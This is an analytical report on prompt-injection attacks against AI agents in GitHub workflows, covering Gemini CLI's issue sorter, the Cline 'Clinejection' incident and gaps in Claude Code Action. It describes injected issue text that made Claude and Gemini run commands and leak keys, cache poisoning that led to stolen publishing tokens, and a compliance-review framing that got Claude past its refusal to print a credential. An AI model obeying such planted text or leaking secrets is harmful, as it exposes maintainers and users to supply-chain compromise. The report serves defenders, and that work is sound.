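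The new check covers only the checkout action, so a workflow can still download the contributor's code with an ordinary Git command. The check also doesn't stop a workflow from inserting a pull request's title or branch name into a shell command, and it doesn't apply to runs triggered by a comment, which is how three of the seven hackerbot-claw attacks started. Workflow authors who need the old behaviour can restore it with a setting whose name includes "unsafe", which GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it.

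The same month, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let owners decide which people and events can start workflows. Under the schedule it announced in November, GitHub uses these rules to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless their owners have a policy that allows it. GitHub had postponed the block by a month and planned two trial periods of two hours each so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. Owners can allow the trigger for specific workflow files. Private repositories are unaffected, and comments can still start workflows.

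### Why reviewing agents want the unsafe trigger

When a pull request comes from a fork, the ordinary `pull_request` trigger doesn't give a reviewing agent the API key it needs to call its model or the write access it needs to post its review.

Hamsen and colleagues advise developers to strictly avoid pull_request_target. The sample workflow they recommend, in which Claude sorts pull requests by title, therefore uses pull_request and takes the Anthropic key from the repository's secrets. GitHub withholds those secrets from pull_request runs triggered from forks, so the workflow can label a colleague's pull request but not one from a stranger's fork. A maintainer can get around this by switching to pull_request_target, as Isbarov and colleagues did, but since the December change, the maintainer of a public repository must also explicitly allow the trigger.

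GitHub advises anyone who keeps the trigger to treat the contributor's code as data and never execute it. A labelling script can follow that advice fully, but an agent is harder to confine because the text it reads can affect which commands it runs. Giving the agent only the changed lines keeps the contributor's files, including any instruction files, off the runner, but the model still reads the stranger's text in a job that contains the key.

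A maintainer could instead look at each pull request and then start the agent's review by hand. This gives up some of the automation for the contributions that most need checking. The approval would also have to apply to one fixed version of the pull request, because a contributor could otherwise edit it before the agent starts, as Khan did with the issue.

GitHub also suggests handling untrusted code in one job and secrets in another. This works well for tests, which can run without secrets and pass their results to the other job. An agent that calls its provider directly needs the key in its own job, but that job doesn't need permission to change the repository. At ambient-code, the job that ran the reviewing agent had that permission anyway.

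## Gemini CLI's issue-sorting agent: keys leaked through a permitted tool

An agent that sorts issues doesn't need pull_request_target to get secrets, because GitHub doesn't withhold them from a run started by a stranger's issue. Google ran such an agent in the public repository of Gemini CLI, its own coding agent. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published in December 2025, showed how a stranger could make that agent publish its keys. Daelman works for Aikido, the security company that later discovered wfx-loot. Aikido uses the name PromptPwnd for any flaw of this kind.

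Google first used the workflow itself to keep up with a large number of contributions, then released it because outside developers asked for it, according to *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, its August 2025 announcement of Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions. Google presented command allowlisting as a security control because it let an owner "explicitly approve every shell command the agent can execute", but Daelman's attack needed only one command, which Google had approved.

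### What the job contained

The agent started work as soon as anyone created or reopened an issue. According to Google's *Automation and triage processes*, a Gemini model compares the issue's title and body with a set of guidelines and labels the issue by project area, type and priority. Another workflow does the same every hour for issues that still have no labels. An attacker whose text confused the agent without producing a leak might therefore get another attempt at the next hourly run without doing anything.

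The workflow placed the issue's title and body in the prompt, between quotation marks, in a numbered list of steps. The agent had access to three credentials: the API key for the Gemini model, an access token for Google Cloud, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could read and write issues and pull requests. It could run four commands, one to print text and three to view, comment on and edit an issue.

Most of this is normally useful for sorting issues, but combining all of it in one job that any GitHub user could start was dangerous.

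### How an approved command published the keys

Daelman's test issue began with a complaint about a broken login button, followed by a passage made to look like an addition to GEMINI.md, the file where a project's owner keeps standing instructions for Gemini CLI. The passage contained instructions for the agent to finish part of its normal work and then replace the issue's text with the Gemini key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

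The model treated the passage as instructions and called the edit command. Nothing blocked the command because it was on the approved list and the GITHUB_TOKEN had permission to edit issues. The command put both credentials in the issue's text, where anyone able to read the issue could copy them. Log masking didn't prevent the leak because the keys never had to pass through the log.

The model may not have handled the actual keys. The injected text referred to them by their environment variable names, and a shell normally replaces such a name with its value just before running a command. A filter that searched the model's output for anything resembling a key could therefore have missed the theft.

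It was reasonable to put the edit command on the list, since GitHub's own tutorial on labelling issues uses it. One of the command's options adds a label, and another replaces the entire text of the issue. Google's list allowed the command without restricting its options, so an agent permitted to label an issue could also publish any text in it.

Taking the edit command off the list would not have been enough, because the other three can also carry a secret out.

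| Approved command | Use in sorting issues | How a secret could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an issue | Apply labels | In the issue's title or text |
| Comment on an issue | Ask for missing details | In a public comment |
| View an issue | Read the report | In a web address that the command contacts |
| Print text | Show a result | In the run's log |

The viewing command can leak secrets because it accepts a web address in place of an issue number, as RyotaK (2026) found while testing Anthropic's agent for *Poisoning Claude Code*. An injected instruction can have the agent add a secret to an address on the attacker's server, which receives the secret when the command tries to open the address. In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) counts printing as another way to leak secrets, since outsiders can read a public repository's logs and masking gives only weak protection.

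Anthropic put a small script in front of the viewing command that accepts only a plain issue number. A project could protect labelling the same way, with a script that accepts only an issue number and a label from a fixed list. An attacker who controlled the agent could then use that script to apply the wrong label, but not to publish a key. Aikido advises against giving the agent any ability to write to issues or pull requests. For an issue sorter, that means moving the labelling into a separate step, as OpenAI did in the Codex repository.

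Google's list may not have restricted the agent at all. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) records that Gemini CLI, before version 0.39.1, ignored detailed lists of allowed commands when it ran in "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call automatically. Lisichkin found Google's sorting workflow using that mode in April 2026. If the workflow also used it in 2025, the agent could have run any command. But Daelman's attack didn't depend on this bug, because a properly enforced list would have allowed the same edit.

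### Environment variables stop only one kind of injection

Google's workflow was designed to prevent shell injection, in which a stranger's text runs as a command, as happened at elementary-data and Nx. The workflow first stored the issue's title and body in environment variables. When a script uses a variable properly, the shell works out which parts of the line are commands before it inserts the variable's value, so a command hidden in the title remains text.

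Although the variables kept the stranger's text from reaching the shell as code, they didn't protect the model, because the text had already replaced the variable's name in the prompt it received. The quotation marks around the issue may show the model where the stranger's text begins and ends, but they don't prevent the model from acting on it. In this case, the model followed instructions in the text and wrote a shell command.

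Moving the issue out of the prompt doesn't solve this either. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code Action, the attack still worked when Claude fetched the text with its own tools. Aikido recommends keeping untrusted text out of prompts where possible and otherwise checking and cleaning it thoroughly. An issue sorter can't avoid untrusted text, because its task is to read it. Cleaning the text is difficult too, since genuine bug reports are full of commands and numbered steps that a filter could easily flag as an attack.

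### What Aikido tested and what it only reported

Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and never obtained a working Google key. The test shows that Google's configuration could leak secrets, but not that anyone stole them. Daelman demonstrated the leak with the Gemini key and the GITHUB_TOKEN, and inferred that the cloud token could have leaked the same way. The inference is reasonable because the cloud token was in the same environment.

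Daelman doesn't say how many attempts the attack took, so its success rate is unknown. The rate matters less because the workflow file was public. An attacker could have copied it, as Aikido did, and tried different wordings in private until one worked. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, makes this argument about a later version of the same workflow.

Aikido reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source software, and Google fixed it within four days. Daelman doesn't describe the fix. By April 2026, the workflow withheld the GITHUB_TOKEN from the agent's step, with a note in the file that the step "runs on untrusted inputs". This kept the token out of the agent's environment, but it was still on the machine. Researchers found further ways to reach credentials in Google's workflows during 2026.

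The evidence for how widespread the problem was is much weaker. Aikido, which sells a product that scans for the flaw, says it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and probably many more, but names none of them. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with affected companies. This is normal, since publishing the details of an unrepaired workflow would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't check the number or tell whether "affected" means that Aikido had a working attack or had only found a risky configuration. Daelman says only some of the workflows had confirmed attack paths and some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions.

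Aikido published its search rules for Opengrep, a free tool that scans code for known patterns, so others can check their own workflows for the same configuration.

The article's claim to be first is doubtful. Its summary calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline, but its body says "one of the first". Khan had already told GitHub in May 2025 how text in an issue could lead Copilot to expose a repository's secrets.

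### Who can start the agent in other products

Google's workflow accepted issues from anyone. Two of the other products Daelman examined refuse strangers unless the project's owner changes a setting.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action checks whether the person who triggered the run has write access to the repository. According to *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the owner can exempt users from this check by naming them in the `allowed_non_write_users` setting and supplying a GitHub token for the run. An asterisk in place of the names exempts everyone. Daelman calls that extremely dangerous and reports that an attacker who can start such a workflow can almost always make it leak a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN.

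Anthropic had also warned about the setting in its security documentation, which RyotaK quotes. It called the setting a significant risk and advised owners to use it only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow contained the asterisk, with a comment explaining that sorting strangers' issues requires it. The comment is correct, because a project can't keep the safe default and also have the agent respond automatically to the public. Many projects used the example, including the setting.

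RyotaK argues that even labelling is too much to allow. A token that can label issues can also edit or delete other people's issues, and the job still needs the project's Anthropic key. At the time, the action also posted a public summary of each run by default, so an agent could leak a secret there even without a tool for posting comments. After RyotaK's report in January 2026, Anthropic turned the summary off by default. It also began removing environment variables from the programs that Claude starts, which makes the keys harder to reach. RyotaK still recommends against the setting.

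OpenAI's Codex Action makes the same check, which the `allow-users` setting relaxes. By default, the action also removes administrator rights on the runner before Codex starts, which is meant to keep the agent from reading the API key out of another program's memory. Daelman therefore considers Codex vulnerable only if the owner has weakened both protections.

A project that uses OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* can lose both protections through a single choice. On Windows runners, the action works only with the "unsafe" option, which removes no privileges, so an owner who opens the agent to everyone leaves the project with neither protection. OpenAI says to use "unsafe" only with a fully trusted prompt, which rules out any prompt that includes a stranger's issue. A different option, "read-only", stops Codex from changing files but may still let it read the key from memory.

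GitHub's AI Inference action only sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so by default an injected instruction can do little. But an owner can add one line to the workflow file to connect the model to GitHub's MCP server, which provides tools for acting on GitHub. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Daelman warns that an attacker could then use those tools with the workflow's privileged token.

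The write-access checks in Claude Code Action and Codex Action apply to the person who starts the run, who may not have written everything the agent reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's bug report, the maintainer passes the check and the model still reads the stranger's text. Because attackers can't start runs themselves, they have to wait for a maintainer to involve the agent. If the repository owner lets anyone start runs, attackers don't have to wait. In February 2026, an attacker exploited a similar configuration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent, and this time the credentials were real.

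## Cline: from an agent with few permissions to the publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in an editor such as VS Code or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Eight weeks later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, using one of the project's tokens that the job running Claude had never contained.

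### A job with one stored secret

Khan, who had found the Copilot flaw, also found this one and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). The maintainers had exempted everyone from Claude Code Action's check for write access, so any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue. Claude could read and edit files, search the web and run any shell command, whereas Google had approved only four commands for its issue sorter.

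According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's GITHUB_TOKEN could write to issues but only read the repository. The one stored secret was the project's Anthropic key. On paper, these credentials were less dangerous than the token in Nx's title check, which could change code.

The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using titles that imitated an error message and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository but led to a commit in a fork, a technique the tj-actions attacker had also used.

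Khan's request was harder to recognise as an attack than the hackerbot-claw requests that Claude refused, because coding agents install packages all the time. The malicious commands were in the package's installation script, which npm runs automatically, so Claude had no chance to inspect them first. It could have avoided the attack only by distrusting the package.

### The cache that connected two workflows

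GitHub's runners start each job on a clean machine, so a job would normally have to download all the project's dependencies again. To save time, a workflow can store files in a cache and restore them in later runs. Workflows request each cache entry by a name called its key. Cline's nightly workflow, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, restored its dependencies from the cache, then built and published a preview version.

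GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that a run's access to caches depends on its branch, not its workflow or job. Runs triggered by a new issue use the default branch, as did Cline's nightly run. The two workflows therefore shared a cache, even though the issue workflow had no caching step.

The narrow GITHUB_TOKEN did not stop Cline's issue workflow from writing to the cache that the publishing workflow used. GitHub explains in a later proposal for isolating caches that every run received a separate credential for the cache, whatever permissions its workflow file set. A maintainer could have reviewed every permission and secret in the issue workflow without seeing that it had this access.

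An attacker who controlled Claude could use that access for cache poisoning, planting altered files for a later workflow to run. The attacker had to store the files under the key that the nightly workflow would request. This key wasn't secret, because the workflow calculated it from the runner's operating system and a public file listing the exact dependencies. Calculating the key this way kept the workflow from reusing outdated dependencies but didn't reveal whether the cached files had been altered.

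GitHub doesn't allow a run to overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue workflow's token didn't have permission to delete one. But each repository's cache is limited to 10 GB by default, and GitHub removes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its limit. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entry, then save a poisoned one under the same key.

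Until late 2025, GitHub enforced its cache limit once every 24 hours. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks from November. Khan and Cline both describe cache removal as immediate, but GitHub's announcement of 20 November (2025) calls it automatic and gives no interval. Khan says an attacker could now complete the replacement within minutes, in a single run. Even with hourly checks, a long job would leave enough time for this.

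The new rule made an existing attack faster. Khan (2024), in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, had already shown that a job with a read-only token and no secrets could reach more privileged workflows through the cache. Khan had first treated such jobs as false alarms in a tool for finding vulnerable workflows. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, describes the same danger. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a route into Google's Angular web framework that began with an ordinary script injection and used cache poisoning. Khan reported it in December 2025, and Google fixed it. The route didn't involve an agent, so removing agents from a pipeline doesn't remove this risk.

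Cline's nightly workflow reinstalled its dependencies after restoring them from the cache, which should have replaced any library an attacker had altered. But a cache entry can contain other files. Khan had published a demonstration tool, Cacheract, that uses a poisoned entry to alter the checkout action's files on the runner. The altered action then runs the attacker's code during its clean-up at the end of the job. In the nightly workflow, that code would have run in a job that had the publishing tokens.

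### Why the nightly tokens could publish production releases

The nightly workflows had three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, another marketplace for editor extensions. Cline's production workflow didn't restore anything from the cache, and a maintainer had to approve its releases. But the tokens used for nightly preview builds could publish production releases too.

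The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and Cline released its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher, so a token for one could publish the other. On npm, a project can restrict a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package. Storing the nightly tokens separately on GitHub would not have changed what they could publish.

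Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced its exposure. That requirement protects the production workflow, but someone with a publishing token can upload a release to the registry without using the workflow.

Khan recommends a separate npm package for nightly versions, a separate publisher on each marketplace, and tokens that work only for that package and those publishers. An attacker who stole a nightly token could then harm people who had chosen to install a nightly version, but not everyone who used Cline.

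### Nearly six weeks without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on X on 18 January, and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number, and the vulnerable workflow was still running.

During that time, someone else found the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports investigating with the help of Claude Code and recovering a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, spelled with a lowercase L to resemble "github-actions", had copied Cline's repository on 28 January and opened the issue 12 minutes later. In the issue's title, the account asked Claude to install a package from the copied repository. About five minutes later,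 the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

The wording closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had kept the report private but had run the working tests in a copy of Cline's repository that was public at the time, so anyone could have read the test issues from 2 January onwards. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity. That fits the wording, although Aikido had already published the general technique and Khan's cache tool was also public.

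Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed at the checkout action's clean-up step, which printed no output. Khan recognised this as a sign of a malformed Cacheract payload. Genuine failures of this step are extremely rare.

Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

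### The rotation that missed the live token

Cline rotated its VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tokens, meaning it replaced them and revoked the old ones. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

Cline checked the result on npm's token management page for its organisation, which listed no active tokens. Cline doesn't explain why the exposed token was missing from the list, but the token probably belonged to an individual user account. The registry's records list the account clinebotorg as the publisher of the unauthorised release, and npm's instructions for finding and revoking tokens start from the user's own profile. If so, the organisation's empty list would have been accurate but wouldn't have included that account's tokens.

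Cline soon received a warning that the rotation had failed. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked every publishing token, including the one for npm.

Cline also said it had checked all releases from 21 December to 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. This was evidence that nobody had published malware during that time, but it couldn't show whether someone had stolen a token and not yet used it. Trying to authenticate with the old npm token would have tested the rotation better, because npm would have rejected a revoked token.

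### cline@2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the cline package. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from version 2.2.3 was an added installation script. Anyone who installed this version of Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the hackerbot-claw attacker reportedly used to find targets later that month.

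*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account had published it without the signed provenance that earlier releases from Cline's pipeline carried. As with Nx, npm installed the release anyway. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later.

StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, which is close to the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Most of the people affected had therefore probably installed or updated Cline as usual. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The editor extensions,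 which millions of developers use, were unaffected.

Researchers disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith called OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, read credentials and keep a background service running on the user's machine. Plate found that the malicious release didn't install or start that service, and compared the attack to a prank. Plate's judgement of the actual harm is better supported because it rests on what the release did, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once running.

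The official advisory rates the severity as low, which Bargury disputes. The rating makes sense for this release, but it doesn't reflect the access the attacker had. With the same token, the attacker could have published a credential stealer to the same users, as happened with Nx.

### Who took the token, and how

Khan was not the attacker. Khan reported the flaw privately four weeks before the attack on Cline's repository, and forwarded the anonymous claim about working credentials. Bargury initially had trouble telling the two apart because Khan's own test accounts also appear in the public records. Khan identified three of them and denied owning glthub-actions.

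Cline confirms less about the theft than many accounts suggest. Its post-mortem presents the vulnerability, the exposed npm token, the failed rotation and the unauthorised release as facts. But it describes the route from an issue title through the cache to the nightly workflow only as something an attacker "could" use, which confirms that the route existed but not that the thief used it.

| Link in the suspected route | Evidence | Strength |
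|---|---|---|
| Someone tried to redirect Cline's agent on 28 January | The recovered issue title and the commit it pointed to | Established |
| Claude ran the attacker's code | Claude did so in all of Khan's tests with similar text | Likely |
| The attacker poisoned the cache | Nightly failures from 31 January to 3 February that match Cacheract | Likely |
| The npm token leaked from a nightly run | The token's presence there and the email of 10 February | Likely, but another leak remains possible |
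| glthub-actions published version 2.3.0 | A similar interest in Cline, but no direct link | Unknown |

The email is stronger evidence than an anonymous claim usually is. Cline believed it had revoked the npm token, but the sender correctly said that the token still worked. The sender had probably tried it, or was in contact with someone who had.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the contents of the script that the attacker wanted Claude to run. The package downloaded the script from a separate page, which the account later deleted. Bargury says in the main text that it could not be recovered, but the accompanying list of evidence marks one copy as recovered. The report doesn't show the script's contents, so readers can't check whether it poisoned the cache. Khan considered the issue workflow the most obvious way in but didn't claim to know that the attacker had used it.

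The evidence about who published version 2.3.0 is weaker still. A draft preserved in Bargury's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) includes the question of whether glthub-actions published it or someone else did, using the stolen tokens. The finished report attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but its evidence about that account comes from January. Bargury also found that the account had tested a repository in which the software company New Relic invited researchers to look for flaws. That and the harmless payload make it plausible that the attack was a demonstration, though nobody had authorised the attacker to test it on Cline's users.

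If the token leaked through the cache, it was almost certainly stolen before Khan's disclosure, though the attacker used it on 17 February. Some accounts, including Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), instead describe an attacker exploiting the flaw eight days after the disclosure. By then, Cline had deleted the issue workflow and stopped restoring caches in its publishing workflows. Khan's article probably didn't give the thief the idea, but it did lead Cline to fix the flaw. Successfully rotating the token on the day of the disclosure would have prevented the release.

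### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline removed the workflows that used agents to review issues and pull requests, and said it would design any replacement with stricter limits on privileges and secrets. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. The second change adds a few minutes of build time, but it would have blocked the suspected route even if Claude had remained in the repository with full shell access.

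Khan also recommended removing the agent's ability to run shell commands or edit files. That would have kept the injected title from starting the package's installation script, though a hijacked agent might still have misused the GitHub commands it needed for its work.

The advisory says Cline now publishes to npm through OIDC instead of with a stored token. But Likhith and Plate found that Cline had already set up OIDC before the unauthorised release. According to Plate, Cline had added it without disabling token publishing. npm accepts both methods unless the owner restricts token publishing, as npm strongly recommends. An attacker could still publish with the exposed token, even though Cline's pipeline no longer needed it.

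On 26 June 2026, GitHub restricted writes to the shared cache. A run that uses the default branch's cache can now restore files but not save them if someone without write access to the repository can trigger it. A stranger's issue could therefore no longer start a run that poisons the cache for a nightly release. Workflows that relied on saving files this way still run, but without saving them, and GitHub advises their owners to fill the cache from a separate, trusted workflow.

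The new restriction depends on which event started the run, so it doesn't cover every agent that reads text from strangers. Scheduled workflows, such as Google's hourly issue sorter for Gemini CLI, can still write to the cache. An attacker who used an injected instruction to gain control of a shell in one could still try to poison the cache.

GitHub has also proposed a setting called `cache-mode`, which would give a workflow or a single job full, read-only or no access to the cache. GitHub suggests "none" for workflows that run agents. It would enforce the choice through the cache credential, so a hijacked agent couldn't override it. Full access would remain the default, so owners would have to restrict each agent's workflow themselves. One developer replied that a nightly build with write access could still poison a release that reads from the same cache, and suggested that npm warn anyone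 publishing from a workflow that has restored cached files.

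## Anthropic's Claude Code Action: the permission check and the identity token

Cline's maintainers had exempted everyone from Claude Code Action's check on who can start a run. If a project keeps the check, a stranger's issue shouldn't reach Claude unless someone with write access to the repository brings Claude in. In 2026, researchers found gaps in this check and in the limits on what Claude could read once a run had started. A project's owner could not have found these gaps by reading the workflow file.

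### A check that let every GitHub App through

RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the first gap to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and published the details on 1 June. The action refused runs started by accounts without write access, but it made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own GitHub accounts. It let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without checking its permissions.

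Anyone can register an App, and an App can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. A stranger could therefore pass the check by opening an issue through an App. Letting Apps pass would be reasonable if only a repository's administrators could give them access.

The action has two modes. In tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions @claude in an issue or comment. In agent mode, Claude starts immediately with a prompt from the workflow's author, which suits automatic jobs such as sorting every new issue. Only tag mode had a second check, which queried GitHub to find out whether the account belonged to a person. Anthropic's documentation for the action, *Security*, had stated since at least November 2025 that bots could not start it by default, which was wrong for agent mode.

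RyotaK tested the gap with the workflow that sorted issues in Claude Code's own repository. The test issue imitated an error message, and Claude ran the commands in it as though recovering from a failed attempt to read the issue. The workflow had approved only one shell command, for listing labels, but Claude Code runs some file-viewing commands without approval. Claude used one to open a Linux file that lists a program's environment variables, then copied the contents into the issue with an updating tool that the workflow allowed. Google's issue sorter had leaked its keys through the same kind of permitted edit.

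### What the identity token was worth

The most valuable items in that environment were not stored secrets. They were an address and a temporary credential for requesting an OIDC token. Claude Code Action uses them to log in as the Claude GitHub App, which a project's administrator installs during setup. The exchange works like this:

1. GitHub gives the job the address and the temporary credential as environment variables.
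2. The action presents the credential at that address and asks for an OIDC token.
3. GitHub returns a signed token that names the workflow and the repository.
4. The action sends the OIDC token to Anthropic's server.
5. The server verifies the token and returns an access token for the Claude App, valid only in that repository.
6. The action uses the access token to push commits and post comments.

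Anyone who obtains the two values from step 1 while they are valid can carry out steps 2 to 5 from another machine. The signature proves which workflow GitHub issued the OIDC token for, but not who is presenting it. With OIDC, the project doesn't have to store a long-lived GitHub password, but the job can still get a powerful token.

The Claude App's token could write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic's setup guide lists only the first three. *Security* also lists workflow files, among the permissions that Anthropic had requested for planned features and was not yet using. This permission made the token more useful to an attacker than a GITHUB_TOKEN, which can't add a workflow like the one the GhostAction attacker used to collect a repository's secrets.

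### Why the action's own repository was at risk

Anthropic ran a similar agent-mode workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have used the gap to change the action's code, which other projects run in their pipelines. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that over 12,000 public workflows use the action.

RyotaK overstates the reach of this attack by describing every user of the action as compromised at the end of it, since a workflow pinned to a full commit hash would have kept running the old code. But Anthropic's examples refer to the action by its v1 tag, and an attacker able to move that tag could have reached the projects that copied them, as happened with tj-actions/changed-files. The altered action would have run in jobs that contain a model key and often have permission to request an OIDC token, and the attacker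 would no longer have needed to manipulate a model's output.

The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used this route on a live target. RyotaK demonstrated it only in test repositories.

### Two modest workflows, chained

On 17 January, RyotaK reported a second problem, which didn't require a GitHub App. It involved two workflows that many projects ran side by side, neither of which looks especially dangerous.

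Anyone could start Anthropic's example issue sorter, whose GITHUB_TOKEN could edit issues but only read code. In the workflow that Anthropic's setup creates, Claude answers trusted users who mention it. This workflow has permission to read the code, issues, pull requests and pipeline results, and to request an OIDC token. It can exchange that token for the Claude App's token, which gives write access to the code, though someone reviewing the workflow file could easily conclude that Claude can't change anything.

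A stranger could start the issue sorter and trick Claude into revealing the GITHUB_TOKEN in the run's public summary. The stranger could then use that token to edit an issue in which a maintainer had just mentioned Claude. The second workflow would start because the maintainer had passed the permission check, but Claude would read the stranger's text as the maintainer's. If Claude followed it and leaked the credentials for the OIDC token, the stranger could complete the exchange and push code.

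This chain is possible but much less reliable than the App route, because a maintainer would have to mention Claude while the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN was still valid. The token would expire with its job, and the sorter in Claude Code's repository gave Claude only five minutes. RyotaK doesn't explain how an attacker could arrange the timing. However, an attacker could keep opening issues to get new tokens, and maintainers of a busy project may mention Claude many times a day.

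Anthropic blocked it by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered the run. Khan's attack on Copilot had relied on the same interval, between a maintainer's approval and when the agent first read the issue. In a related flaw, a trusted user started the run but a stranger's pull request supplied the configuration. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) lists this flaw as fixed in version 1.0.74.

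### Bots that the check knows only by name

Since the January fix, bots can start Claude in either mode only if the owner lists them in the `allowed_bots` setting. The fix broke the AI code review of patches to part of the Linux kernel. The maintainers found that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug" and added the setting.

The action doesn't check whether a listed bot has write access or is installed on the repository. An asterisk in the setting admits every App, including one an attacker has just registered. Listing bots by name is safer, but Wiz found that an attacker can register an App under a listed name if nobody else holds it. OpenAI's Codex Action had a similar weakness when an owner allowed bots.

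Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, is a harder case because its name is genuine. Several popular projects allow it to start Claude. But a stranger can ask Dependabot to act on a pull request, and GitHub then records Dependabot as the account behind the run. In Wiz's test, the action refused a run that the researcher started but accepted one after the researcher involved Dependabot. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone without its privileges can direct.

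In response, OpenAI let owners name individual bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic updated its documentation to warn that the action doesn't check the repository permissions of allowed bots. OpenAI's response is better because it also protects owners who never read the documentation.

These two companies still do more than most. Google's Gemini action, GitHub's AI Inference and Anthropic's separate Claude Code Security Review don't check who started the run. A workflow's author has to add the check, for example by accepting comments only from the project's owner, members and collaborators.

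### Commands in a sandbox, file reading outside it

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic began removing secrets from the environment of any command that Claude runs. On Linux runners, the action could also run these commands in Bubblewrap, a sandboxing program. The action turns the removal on automatically if the owner lets people without write access start Claude. A command that opens the file RyotaK used can then read only its own cleaned-up environment.

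Claude Code also has a tool for reading files. On 5 June 2026, Microsoft's threat-intelligence team disclosed that Anthropic had not given this tool the same protection. A shell command starts a new program, but this tool runs inside the main Claude Code process, which needs the project's Anthropic key to call the model. When Claude opened the same Linux file with this tool, it got the main process's variables, including the key.

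Microsoft tested this in a workflow that was open to everyone, so that Anthropic's protections would be on. Two other safeguards might have protected the key. Claude tends to refuse to print a credential it recognises, and GitHub blanks out text that looks like a known type of key. The researchers got past both by presenting the task as a compliance review and having Claude alter the key before printing it. An attacker could then have collected the key from a comment, a web request or, in some configurations, the run's log.

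The researchers first asked an AI model to look for weaknesses from inside a running job, without the source code. It found nothing useful in an hour. They then gave it the action's code, guided its analysis and found the flaw. Anthropic publishes that code, so attackers can use the same method.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open certain sensitive system files. This fix is narrower than sandboxing the tool, because it protects only those files and a job can contain credentials in many others. Wiz lists commonly used actions that log in to Google Cloud, AWS, Azure or Docker and save the resulting credentials as ordinary files on the runner.

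Models may also be less careful with these files than with the secrets a workflow names. Wiz opened an issue asking Gemini for an inventory to use in a changelog. Gemini refused to post the result as an issue, but it printed a Google Cloud credential file in the run's log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a file contained secrets, but only after reading it. Wiz had turned on a setting that logs the full result of every step, so the secrets were in the log before Claude could withhold them. The setting is off by default, but GitHub's debug mode turns it on.

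Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets through the agent's tools, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent that sorts issues and applies labels itself needs both untrusted input and the ability to make changes. Its safety therefore depends on keeping secrets away from every tool it has, and Anthropic had overlooked one of Claude Code Action's tools.

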